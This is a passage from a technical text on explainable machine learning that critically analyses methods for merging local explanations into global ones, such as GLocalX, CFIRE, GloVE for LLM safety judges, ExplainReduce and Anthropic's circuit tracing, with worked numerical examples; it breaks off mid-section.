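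### Joining two rules

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges local rules into a small global set. It starts with each rule in its own set and merges the sets two at a time, trying the most similar pair first. The similarity of two sets is the number of inputs that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers.

Suppose LORE has produced these two rules:

- If age is 25 to 45, income is at least 40,000 and there are at most two debts, approve.
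- If age is 35 to 60 and income is at least 30,000, approve.

Out of 200 applicants, the first rule covers 40, the second covers 50, and both cover 30. At least one rule covers 60 applicants, so the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5.

Both rules lead to approval, so GLocalX joins them. It widens the range of each shared feature to cover both original ranges, and it drops any feature that appears in only one rule. The result is "if age is 25 to 60 and income is at least 30,000, approve."

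The new rule covers a 28-year-old with an income of 32,000 and five debts. The first original rule excludes this person because of the income and debts, and the second because of the age, so neither provides evidence that the model would approve the loan. Suppose the joined rule covers 80 of the 200 applicants, including 20 that neither original rule covered. If the model approves 57 of the 60 applicants the original rules covered but only 8 of the 20 new ones, the share of covered applicants that the model approves falls from 95% to 81%. This is combining error, and it would occur even if both local rules were perfect.

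A join is also defined for ranges with a gap between them. In the slides *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*, Setzu joins ages 15 to 20 with ages 25 to 40 to get 15 to 40, which adds people in their early twenties whom neither rule covered. The published GLocalX algorithm should never join such ranges, because it joins two rules only when some input satisfies both, and that input's age must lie in both ranges. The example with the 28-year-old can still happen, because even when two rules' ranges overlap on every feature, their join can include combinations of values that neither rule covered.

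### Cutting back conflicts and accepting a merge

If two rules cover the same input but lead to different outputs, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity and cuts its ranges out of the other. Suppose a third rule refuses applicants aged 20 to 30 with incomes from 20,000 to 40,000, and has lower fidelity than the joined rule. The two conflict only for ages 25 to 30 with incomes from 30,000 to 40,000, a quarter of the third rule's area. But GLocalX cuts each feature separately, which leaves the third rule with only ages 20 to 25 and incomes from 20,000 to 30,000. It loses three quarters of its area, most of which was not in conflict, and no rule now covers a 22-year-old who earns 35,000.

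GLocalX then scores the merge with a version of the Bayesian information criterion, which normally favours statistical models that fit the data well and have few parameters. GLocalX uses fidelity in place of fit and average rule length in place of the number of parameters. It accepts the merge if the merged set scores at least as well as the two original sets side by side. Otherwise it tests the next most similar pair, and it stops when no pair passes. In the loan example, the join lowers fidelity but shortens the average rule from 2.5 conditions to 2, so the decision depends on the relative weights of fidelity and rule length.

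This test can prevent a join from extending too far, but only where there are data. GLocalX draws a batch of 128 inputs for each merge. If 1% of the population falls in the corner that the join adds, about 28% of batches contain nobody from that corner. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that poor rules can enter the final set by happening to do well on one batch.

Finally, a filter keeps only the highest-fidelity rules for each output, and the user chooses how many. For a new input, GLocalX predicts using the most accurate rule that covers it, or defaults to the majority output if no rule does.

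### Results of GLocalX

Setzu and colleagues explained eight models trained on four datasets. Three of the datasets are public and concern personal income, German loan applicants and the COMPAS defendants, and the fourth contains tax-fraud records from the Italian economics ministry. LORE supplied one rule per explained record, from about 200 for the German loans to more than 6,800 for income. The rivals included two decision trees and CPAR, a rule learner, all of which learned directly from the model's outputs without any local explanations. One tree could have at most four levels. Setzu's slides give the averages over the eight models, with fidelity measured on held-out inputs:

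| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local rules, unmerged | 76.8% | 2,660 | 4.1 |
| GLocalX | 85.1% | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Tree with at most four levels | 85.5% | 29 | 2.6 |
| CPAR | 86.6% | 92 | 3.1 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5% | 1,037 | 6.6 |

Merging improves on the plain list of local rules. The difference was largest on COMPAS, where the full list of 1,515 rules matched the models on 63% to 70% of inputs and GLocalX matched them on 76% to 87%. The list probably does badly because each rule also applies to inputs far from the one it was made for, where nobody checked it. Stricter filtering did not reduce fidelity, which went from 83% to 84% as the average number of rules fell from 31 to fewer than four.

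GLocalX compares less favourably with the small tree, which reached the same fidelity without local explanations. GLocalX's advantage here is a shorter list of rules, though each rule is longer. Setzu and colleagues did not compare GLocalX with a baseline that always gives the model's more common output, which can achieve high fidelity when one output is much more common than the other. Seppäläinen and colleagues later found that their own method took a few seconds and GLocalX took hundreds or thousands, with comparable fidelity.

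Individual rules can be hard to interpret even when the whole set scores well. For a random forest trained on COMPAS, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which agreed with the model on 86% of inputs. One of the six predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend. Another predicts that anyone with less than a certain amount of past prison time will reoffend. These predictions seem backwards, and they conflict with Setzu and colleagues' own figures, in which defendants under the "will reoffend" rules averaged 9.9 prior offences and the others averaged 2.8. The printed labels may be switched. If they are not, the rules make sense only together with the accuracy ranking that decides between them, because a man under 45 with five prior offences and little past prison time satisfies both. Three of the six are also special cases of other rules in the set with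 the same output.

### Mining features that recur

*CFIRE* (2025) builds rules from any local method that can name the important features for an input, including attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. It first looks for closed frequent itemsets, which are sets of features that often appear together in explanations and that no larger set matches in frequency. Suppose the explanations for four approved applicants name these features:

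- income and debts
- income and debts
- income, debts and age
- income.

If "frequent" means appearing at least twice, then income, debts, and the pair of income and debts are all frequent. Income appears four times, and the other two appear three times each. Debts alone is not closed, because the pair appears just as often. This leaves income alone and the pair as the closed frequent sets.

CFIRE sets the ranges in its rules by computing the smallest box that contains a group of examples. If the three applicants with the pair earn 41,000, 45,000 and 60,000 and have zero, two and one debts, the box is an income of 41,000 to 60,000 with at most two debts. It excludes someone who earns 70,000, whereas a rule like "income at least 41,000" would include them. But the box still covers combinations that none of the three applicants has, such as an income of 60,000 with two debts, so CFIRE reduces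 the error of covering cases beyond the evidence without removing it.

Local methods often disagree about which features matter for the same output. CFIRE therefore builds a separate rule set from each method's explanations and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's outputs on the input samples. CFIRE was tested on 700 models across 14 datasets, with results for each local method. One aim was for models that perform equally well to get equally good explanations, even if they work differently inside.

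Choosing this way settles the disagreement by fidelity, not faithfulness. In the switch model with the lamp, an attribution method that wrongly named the lamp would lead to rules just as accurate as those from a method that named the switch, so CFIRE's selection would not favour the correct rules. Choosing on the same samples that produced the rules also favours rule sets that overfit those samples. Even with better local explanations, the global rules still need checking. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) starts from feature sets that provably guarantee each output, but can only measure how well its global rules agree with the model.

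*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* builds rules about image parts from local explanations. Each local explanation is a smallest set of image segments that keeps at least 90% of the model's score when the rest of the image is blurred. But translating segments into parts loses detail, and the same parts, such as a head, a wing and a beak, might suffice for several bird species. The resulting rules therefore can't replace the model.

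### GloVE: "because" and "despite"

Many companies now use a language model as a judge, for example to decide whether a prompt to another model is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge with rules about concepts, since the reasons people care about in text are often ones that no single word expresses. The local method is CLoVE, and GloVE merges its results.

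One judge labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE explains this in three steps:

1. A second language model writes arguments for "harmful" and for "harmless" and condenses them into short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each answer. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model acting as verifier removes any concept that these words do not support.

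The result is that the question is harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and the genuine inquiry. The "despite" part can help someone correct the judge, because it suggests an exception they could add to the judge's instructions.

GloVE puts all the local explanations into one graph. Each concept is a node, with the concepts for "harmful" on one side and those for "harmless" on the other. Arrows run from each "because" concept to the "despite" concepts in the same explanation. GloVE then repeatedly picks a cluster of concepts with similar meanings and uses a language model to generate several labels for it. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label (for example, that "stabbing" entails "violence"). GloVE chooses the label that the most concepts entail with a probability above a threshold,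 replaces those concepts with the label, and attaches their arrows to it.

GloVE turns the final graph into rules by combining each concept with the concepts its arrows point to. A rule might be "harmful if the prompt asks for weapon instructions, despite a video-game context or an educational purpose." It applies when the first concept and at least one of the "despite" concepts are present. Taken literally, it would not apply to a request for weapon instructions with no such context, even though that is the clearest case of harm.

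Merging concepts can also extend a rule beyond its evidence, much as joining loan rules does. Suppose one explanation connects weapon instructions to a video-game context, and another connects poison recipes to a gardening question. If GloVE merges weapon instructions and poison recipes into "dangerous instructions," the new node has arrows to both contexts. The rule now covers weapon instructions in a gardening question, which neither local explanation mentioned. Gajcin and colleagues prove that every original arrow has a counterpart in the final graph, so merging does not lose connections, but this does not show that the new combinations are correct.

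The entailment check does not prevent this either, because it tests only whether each concept falls under the label, and a vague label can pass. "Stabbing," "poisoning" and "cutting off heads" all entail "violence," but they also entail "sensitive topic," which covers many harmless prompts too. Choosing the label that the most concepts entail may favour the vaguer one. The guarantee also weakens with each round of merging, because the proven lower bound includes a factor equal to the threshold raised to the power of the number of rounds. With a threshold of 0.8, that factor falls to 0.33 after five rounds.

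### How well GloVE's rules match the judges

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, using seven datasets of harmful and harmless text. They compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that finds locally important words and fits a decision tree to them. The table shows averages over the seven datasets. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules and the judge agree. The F1 score is high only if the rules flag most of what the judge flags and little else.

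| Judge | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | GloVE | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Granite Guardian | GELPE | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LlamaGuard | GloVE | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| LlamaGuard | GELPE | 0.80 | 0.60 |

GloVE does much better than GELPE for Granite Guardian. For LlamaGuard, the two methods have similar accuracy, but GELPE's low F1 score suggests that it labeled nearly everything harmless on some datasets.

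Some of the highest scores come from easy tests. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so rules that flag everything agree with any judge that also flags everything. Both methods reached at least 0.97 there for LlamaGuard. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like the one about the fish. "Because" and "despite" should be most useful for these prompts, but GloVE's accuracy on XSTest was only 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for LlamaGuard.

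Removing the FactReasoner check lowered accuracy sharply in some cases and raised it in others. For Granite Guardian, accuracy fell from 0.99 to zero on SimpleSafetyTests. For LlamaGuard, it fell from 0.77 to 0.32 on the SafeRLHF dataset but rose from 0.57 to 0.69 on XSTest. Gajcin and colleagues write that fidelity fell on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but their table shows accuracy on HarmBench rising from 0.93 to 1.0. Small differences mean little, because GloVE with the check scored 0.83 on one dataset in the main experiment and 0.74 on the same dataset in this one. The check seems to prevent some very bad rule sets but doesn't reliably improve ordinary ones.

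Gajcin and colleagues also tested GloVE's rules on rewritten prompts, and they treat the rules' stable accuracy as a strength. When they added unrelated text before and after prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29, while the rules' accuracy rose by 0.04. This would be an advantage if the rules were meant to replace the judge, but it is a fault in an explanation, because the judge makes many mistakes on the altered prompts that the rules do not reproduce.

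In a user study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues saw rules from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted a judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with GELPE's, not a significant difference, but they rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04). Gajcin and colleagues concede that people struggled to understand the rules, which suggests that high fidelity is not enough to make a rule set informative.

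### What the checks establish when a language model writes the reasons

GloVE gets its local reasons from a language model other than the judge. This model is given the prompt and the decision, and writes a plausible case for that decision, as it would for the opposite one. The verifier then checks whether the important words support each concept, and FactReasoner checks whether each concept falls under a broader label. Both checks compare pieces of text without running the judge.

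In CLoVE, only LIME tests the judge's behaviour, and it can show that "cut off" matters but not why. The phrase could support "violence," "distressing imagery" or "animal cruelty," or the judge may react only to the phrase itself. All of these would pass the verifier. Gajcin and colleagues describe the verified concepts as causally sufficient to change the judge's decision, but their algorithm does not test this. A direct test would change one concept at a time, for example by moving the same question from a kitchen to a crime scene, and check whether the judge's answer changes as the rule predicts. Lapuschkin and colleagues did an equivalent test by erasing the tag from a horse photograph.

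Even a rule with high fidelity may not explain the judge, because someone has to decide whether "distressing imagery" is present in a new prompt before the rule can apply. If a language model decides this, its own criteria for harm become part of the explanation. The rule "harmful if the prompt requests something harmful" could have very high fidelity and explain nothing about the judge. A rule about income avoids this problem because anyone can check whether a number is above 38,000.

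GloVE's checks can remove concepts unrelated to the important words, and labels that do not fit the concepts beneath them. A rule that passes these checks agrees with LIME's word scores, but it is a hypothesis about the judge that people still have to test on the judge.

### Combining within one type of dialogue turn

One way to limit overreach is to combine explanations only within groups of similar inputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, tried this with a model that detects whether a customer in a service chat is a person or a chatbot. They divided the customers' text by dialogue act, meaning its function in the conversation, such as stating the preferred area for a hotel. They combined word attributions separately for each act and compared the results with lists combined over the whole dataset.

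They tested the lists with the same kind of deletion test as van der Linden and colleagues, deleting up to 20 words. Deleting the words on the lists for the relevant acts changed the model's output more than deleting the words on the global list. The difference was statistically significant in all eight combinations of chat topic (hotel or travel), text source (human or chatbot) and combining rule (they tried two).

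Vocabulary probably explains part of this result. A list for turns about hotel areas contains words that often occur in such turns, whereas many words on a global list are missing from any given message, and deleting a missing word does nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scores are lower on human text, which is more varied, because of a lack of shared words. The result therefore shows that narrower lists are more relevant to individual messages, but it does not show that the detector uses a different strategy for each dialogue act.

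Dialogue acts also provide an assignment rule. The system identifies the acts in a new message and looks up their lists, without first explaining the message. It can misidentify the acts. A message with several acts gets the sum of their word scores, even if the detector treats the combination differently from its parts.

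## Replacing a model with a handful of local models: ExplainReduce

Joining two local rules can produce a rule that neither of them supports. A method that only selects explanations avoids this problem because it leaves each one unchanged. SP-LIME works this way, but it selects explanations by the words they mention, without regard to what they predict. Seppäläinen and colleagues developed ExplainReduce, which selects local surrogates by how well they predict the model's outputs. It aims to find a handful that can replace the whole model.

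### The loss matrix

A local surrogate comes from one input, but it is a formula, so it gives a prediction for any input. A formula fitted to one loan applicant may work for thousands of others. ExplainReduce finds out by trying every surrogate on every input. The results form a loss matrix with one row per surrogate and one column per input:

L_ij = ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j))

Here f is the model, g_i is surrogate i, and the loss ℓ is zero when their outputs are equal and grows as the outputs move apart. For numerical outputs, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the squared difference. For class probabilities, they use the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. This distance ranges from 0 to 1. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two classes and the surrogate assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.024.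 Filling in the matrix takes little compute because the model runs only once per input and the surrogates are simple formulas.

Two numbers summarise how well a set S of surrogates does on n inputs. One is input coverage, which the first section introduced:

C(S) = (number of inputs j for which the smallest L_ij in S is at most ε) / n

The other is the average loss, which uses the same smallest entries but takes their size into account:

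A(S) = (1/n) · Σ_j (smallest L_ij in S)

The paper calls the average loss "fidelity," so lower fidelity is better there, the reverse of the usual meaning.

A coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing ε. In one experiment, Seppäläinen and colleagues set ε at the 10th percentile of all the entries in the matrix. Each surrogate then covers a tenth of the inputs on average, even if all the surrogates are poor, because ε would then be larger. Coverage with this kind of threshold is useful for comparing two selections from the same matrix, but it can't show that the surrogates are accurate.

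### Three ways to choose

The user decides how many surrogates to keep, k, and what the selection should optimise. The options are the highest input coverage, the lowest average loss, or a balance of the two:

U(S) = λ · C(S) + (1 − λ) · (A₀ − A(S)) / A₀

where A₀ is the average loss of some baseline, such as a single model. Seppäläinen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and found that the results did not depend much on it.

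There are about 255 billion ways to choose five surrogates from 500, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy algorithm. It has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, although for average loss the guarantee applies to the reduction from the baseline, not to the loss itself.

In the following example there are four surrogates and six inputs, ε is 1, and the user wants to keep two surrogates.

| Surrogate | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Inputs covered | Average loss |
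|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3.67 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6.33 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |

To maximise coverage, the algorithm starts with A, which covers four inputs. B and D would add nothing, because A already covers B's three inputs and D covers none. C adds input 5, so the algorithm picks A and C, which together cover 83% of the inputs with an average loss of 1.83.

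To minimise loss, the algorithm starts with D, whose loss is never very low or very high. Adding A then lowers the average loss the most, to 1.17. A and D cover only 67% of the inputs, but their loss on input 6 is 2, compared with 7 for A and C. This improvement doesn't increase coverage, because 2 is still above the threshold.

The balanced version picks A first, and its second choice depends on the baseline A₀. If A₀ is 6, the pair A and C scores 0.76 and the pair A and D scores 0.74, so it picks C. If A₀ is 3, the scores are 0.61 and 0.64, so it picks D. Changing the baseline therefore changes the weight of coverage relative to loss, even with λ fixed at 0.5.

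### How many surrogates are enough?

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on twelve datasets, six with numerical outputs and six with classes. The smallest described 2,059 used cars and the largest 266,421 particle jets. The models included random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and the surrogates came from several local methods, including LIME, SHAP and SLISEMAP. For each held-out input, the researchers used the surrogate belonging to the nearest training input.

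Five surrogates often matched the full set of 500 in loss on held-out inputs, and sometimes had a lower loss. The loss fell steeply as k rose to about five and then levelled off. All three selection rules did better than picking surrogates at random. Minimising loss and using the balanced score both gave lower losses than maximising coverage, and the balanced score gave nearly as much coverage as the coverage rule.

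Five surrogates can outperform the 500 they came from because ExplainReduce favours surrogates that predict well for many inputs. With the full set, a new input gets the surrogate made for its nearest neighbour, which may fit few other inputs.

The method also doesn't need a surrogate for every input. When the researchers selected from random subsets of the surrogates, the loss on held-out inputs soon stopped improving as the subsets grew, so they made 500 the default. This greatly reduces the computation needed with methods such as LIME. At 1,000 altered copies per explanation, 500 explanations take 500,000 runs of the model, while explaining every particle jet would take 266 million.

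Seppäläinen and colleagues tested how close the greedy algorithm comes to optimal by computing the optimal sets of five from 100 LIME surrogates on four datasets. Greedy selection reached 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage. Its average loss was 1.25 to 2.08 times that of the optimal sets on the training inputs but only 1.01 to 1.20 times on held-out inputs, so most of the optimal sets' advantage in loss did not carry over to new data.

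An earlier version of the paper also reports using k-means clustering to reduce the set. The clustered sets covered too few inputs and had higher losses than the sets chosen by optimisation. Clustering may still give composites that are easier to interpret, since it follows the structure of the data.

### Known regimes and particle jets

In the synthetic test from the first section, each of the four clusters had its own location, so an input and its nearest neighbour usually followed the same linear formula. This made new inputs easy to assign. If the formula had depended on one yes-or-no feature among eleven, nearest neighbours would have been less reliable.

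The particle-jet data are more realistic, but nobody knows the true modes of the model. When protons collide at high energy, they can produce quarks or gluons, which turn into sprays of particles called jets. The model is a random forest trained to classify simulated jets as quark jets or gluon jets, using seven measurements of each jet.

The local method was SLISEMAP, by Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), which fits all the surrogates at once. It places every input on a two-dimensional map and gives each one a linear or logistic surrogate. Each surrogate must also fit the other inputs, with weights that fall exponentially with distance on the map. SLISEMAP adjusts the map and the surrogates together to reduce the total weighted loss, which brings inputs that suit the same surrogate close together. Unlike LIME, it uses only real inputs, so it never runs the model on a physically impossible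 jet.

In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data* (2023), Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues grouped such formulas into five clusters and studied the average formula in each. They warned that inputs in sparse parts of the map can have formulas very different from these averages. ExplainReduce instead used the balanced rule to choose four of 500 formulas. These four resembled the earlier averages and agreed with particle physics. For example, wide jets are more likely to come from gluons, and the formula assigned to the most clearly quark-like and gluon-like jets had large positive coefficients for two measures of width.

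This agreement shows that the formulas are plausible, but it is weak evidence that the forest has four modes, because a single formula for all the jets might also associate wide jets with gluons. Small losses can also be misleading here. In the comparison with exact solutions, five LIME surrogates had an average loss of about 0.02 on held-out jets. A surrogate that gives a probability of 0.62 when the forest gives 0.80 has that loss.

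### When one linear model does better

On the Adult dataset, a set of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a single linear model had a lower loss on held-out people than even the full set of local surrogates. But the linear model covered only about 60% of the inputs, while the local surrogates covered more and had a lower loss on the training inputs. The single model also outperformed the local surrogates on at least one other dataset.

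This is partly because coverage depends only on how many losses are small, while the average also depends on how large the others are. In the worked example, surrogate A covers four inputs and D covers none, but D has the lower average loss because A is far off on inputs 5 and 6. A single linear model can be like D, slightly wrong for many people but badly wrong for few.

Coverage also assumes that each input gets the best surrogate in the set. Under this assumption, A and C have an average loss of 1.83, lower than D's 2.00. But if the assignment rule gives input 4 to C instead of A, the loss on that input rises from 1 to 6 and the average rises to 2.67. Coverage stays at 83% because the set still contains an accurate surrogate for input 4. This error can't happen with a single model, because there is no assignment step.

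Wrong assignments may not be the only cause on Adult, since local surrogates can also overfit the training inputs. One way to test this is to give each held-out person the surrogate whose prediction is closest to the model's output. If the loss then drops below that of the single model, the surrogates are good enough and the problem is the assignment rule. If it doesn't, the surrogates fail on new people.

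Whatever the cause, the single linear model is the better choice for predicting the model's outputs for new people in this dataset, and it is also shorter. GLocalX had a similar problem, since a small decision tree matched its fidelity without using any local explanations. A composite is therefore worth choosing for prediction only if it beats a simple global surrogate on held-out inputs.

### Which surrogate applies to a new input?

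During selection, ExplainReduce assigns each training input to the surrogate with the lowest loss. Doing the same for a new input would require the model's output, so ExplainReduce uses the surrogate assigned to the nearest training input, measured by straight-line distance.

This goes wrong when the distance depends on features that the model doesn't use. In the switch model from the first section, which doesn't use x2, suppose a new input has x1 = 2, x2 = 0 and the switch on (x3 = 1). One training input differs from it only in having the switch off, at a distance of 1, and another differs only in having x2 = 1.5, at a distance of 1.5. The nearest neighbour therefore has the wrong switch setting, and the composite predicts −2 instead of 2. This kind of error becomes more likely when there are many irrelevant features. Leaving x2 out of the distance would avoid the error here, but that requires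 already knowing something about how the model works.

One of the paper's measures, instability, gives some idea of how safe the nearest-neighbour rule is. It is the average loss of each input's assigned surrogate on that input's five nearest neighbours. A low value means that using a neighbour's surrogate does little harm. Small selected sets of surrogates had values similar to the full set's.

A softer rule weights each surrogate according to the input and sums the weighted predictions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes hybrid schemes of this kind. Soft weights avoid sudden jumps between surrogates, but they can bring back the problem with averaging. In the switch model, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two correct formulas give a prediction of 0.2 times x1, which is wrong in both modes.

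A user who can run the model and only wants to explain its output can easily use that output to find the lowest-loss surrogate. SLISEMAP also uses the output when it adds a new point to its map. But a surrogate can match one output by accident. When the switch is on, the formula "minus x1" has a loss of 4 times x1 squared, so with ε = 0.25 it counts as accurate whenever x1 is between −0.25 and 0.25. In that range its output is close to the model's, but its slope has the wrong sign. Checking the surrogate on a few altered copies of the input would expose the error.

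Seppäläinen and colleagues also suggest that a new input may be an outlier if none of the selected surrogates fits the model's output for it, or if the best-fitting surrogate differs from the one that fits similar training inputs.

Nearest-neighbour assignment has a further drawback for a human reader. The reader sees four or five formulas, but the rule for choosing between them is a lookup in the training data, not a stated condition such as "use this formula when the switch is on." Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores where the inputs for each surrogate lie, and they propose arranging the inputs on a map so that each surrogate gets a continuous region. A map would help people see the groups, but they would still have to work out which features separate them.

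### Inputs that no surrogate explains

ExplainReduce assumes that, for every input, the starting set contains at least one surrogate with a loss of at most ε. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest that fitting a surrogate to each input achieves this. Their default is 500 surrogates, which is too few for every input in a large dataset to have its own. If a group makes up 0.2% of the inputs, there is a 37% chance that 500 randomly chosen inputs include none from that group.

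A surrogate may be inaccurate even at the input it was fitted to. Some of LORE's decision trees disagreed with the model on the defendant they were meant to explain, and a straight line fits badly where the model's output curves sharply. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), Shrestha, Dubey and Liu replaced the usual local surrogates with splines, which are built from pieces that can bend where they meet. This reduced the root mean square error by an average of 32% compared with other local methods. ExplainReduce could also select from these surrogates, because it needs only their predictions, but readers would find them harder to understand than linear formulas.

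When the assumption fails, even the full starting set leaves some inputs uncovered, and no selection from it can cover more. In the worked example, the assumption fails for input 6, whose best surrogate has a loss of 2. The coverage rule ignores this input and can leave it with a loss of 7. The loss rule can lower that loss, but only by choosing a mediocre surrogate. Raising ε to 2 would make the assumption true without improving any explanation.

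This problem is easy to detect on inputs where the model's output is known. The user can find the smallest entry in each column of the loss matrix and list the inputs where it is above ε. If these inputs have something in common, such as a high income or a rare disease, the composite should come with a warning about them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting coverage and flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

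### An integer program that leaves some inputs out

An earlier method by Li, Cummings and Mintz, published in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, restricts each local explanation to a region. Every explainer applies only within a certain radius of the input it came from, and it can give no answer outside. The method solves this problem:

maximise the number of inputs inside at least one chosen region, using at most K explainers, each with a fidelity of at least φ

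Fidelity here is the share of inputs in an explainer's region on which the explainer agrees with the model. Li and colleagues had medical uses in mind, so they require every chosen explainer to reach a fidelity of φ, rather than only the average. Raising φ generally lowers coverage because fewer explainers qualify.

Here, unlike in ExplainReduce, an input counts as covered if it lies close enough to the centre of a region, even if the explainer is wrong on that input. The advantage is that the regions also determine which explainer to use for a new input, without needing the model's output. A new input outside every region gets no explanation instead of a bad one.

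Li and colleagues turn the problem into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem with whole-number variables that commercial software can solve. One variable records whether the program chooses explainer i, another whether input j counts as covered, and a third, z_ij, whether explainer i covers input j. The fidelity requirement for each explainer is

Σ_j ([1 if g_i(x_j) = f(x_j), otherwise 0] − φ) · z_ij ≥ 0

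With φ = 0.9, each agreement adds 0.1 and each disagreement subtracts 0.9, so an explainer needs nine agreements for every disagreement.

However, the published constraints prevent z_ij from being 1 if input j is outside the region, but don't force it to be 1 if the input is inside. Suppose a region contains ten inputs and the explainer agrees with the model on eight. Its fidelity is 0.8, so it should fail. But the program can count only the eight agreements and accept the explainer. A new input in that region would then get an explainer that is wrong more often than φ allows. Adding a constraint that forces the program to count every input in a chosen region would fix this.

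In one experiment, Li and colleagues explained a random forest that sorted 779 people into four subtypes of Parkinson's disease progression and a healthy group. With φ = 0.9, their method reached 90% fidelity but covered only 40% to 50% of the data. Decision trees trained on the forest's outputs reached about 70% fidelity on all the data. The published abstract reports both fidelity figures but not the coverage.

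The two percentages are hard to compare because they refer to different people. The trees might also reach 90% on the people whom the chosen regions cover, if those people are easy to classify. If the regions cover 45% of people, a user would need another explanation that is right for 54% of the rest to match the trees on the whole population. When the forest predicted only whether someone had Parkinson's disease, the method did not beat the trees on fidelity or coverage. On a second dataset, with sensor readings from 14 older people getting in and out of bed, the method had the highest fidelity, but one kind of decision tree came close.

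### Comparing the combining methods

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the balanced version of ExplainReduce with SP-LIME, GLocalX and the integer program. The running times are for the Adult dataset, on the same hardware.

| Method | What it can combine | What it optimises | How a new input gets an explanation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | Attributions | Feature coverage | The user judges | Seconds |
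| GLocalX | Rules for classifiers | Fidelity and short rules | The input meets a rule's conditions | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |
| Integer program | Local explainers of classifiers | Inputs within a radius, with a minimum fidelity | The input lies in a region | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |
| ExplainReduce | Any surrogate that makes predictions | Input coverage, average loss or both | Nearest training input | Seconds |

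The integer program is slow partly because it has a variable for every pair of explainer and input, or 250,000 variables for 500 explainers and 500 inputs. ExplainReduce also computes a large matrix, but then needs only k passes through it.

On Adult, ExplainReduce matched or beat the other methods on loss, for both training and held-out inputs, and on training coverage. Loss and coverage are also what it optimises. The comparison supports using ExplainReduce to choose surrogates that predict well, but a user who wants to see many suspicious words, or to know where an explanation stops applying, has reasons to prefer one of the other methods.

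The comparison with GLocalX is even weaker evidence about which method is better, because both methods started from LORE's rules, which predicted so poorly that every method could match the full set on held-out inputs with only a few of them. Seppäläinen and colleagues did not include *CFIRE*, a more recent method for classifiers on tabular data.

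## From circuit graphs of single prompts to circuits of a language model

The surrogates that ExplainReduce selects imitate only a model's outputs. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, built a surrogate that also imitates the model's internal steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses it to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a local explanation of why a language model continued one text, called the prompt, with a particular word. Its nodes are mainly internal features of the model, and its edges show each feature's effect on other features and on the output. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

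### Building the graph

A language model splits text into tokens and gives every possible next token a score. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes it at each token. Both add their results to a running total that later layers take as input. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons can be hard to interpret.

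Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that reproduces the output of every MLP block using more readable units. They call these units features. Unlike income or age in a loan application, these features are inside the model, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The activations of the features in one layer are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

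where x is the running total and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The estimated MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k, with k running from 1 to ℓ

Training penalises the squared error of ŷ and the activity of the features, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

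The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two models probably agree more often on ordinary text.

A surrogate that is wrong this often can't explain individual outputs, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and its estimate, and add that difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, to those of the original model. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that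 prompt. It would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match isn't evidence that the internal steps are right.

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature s to feature t is

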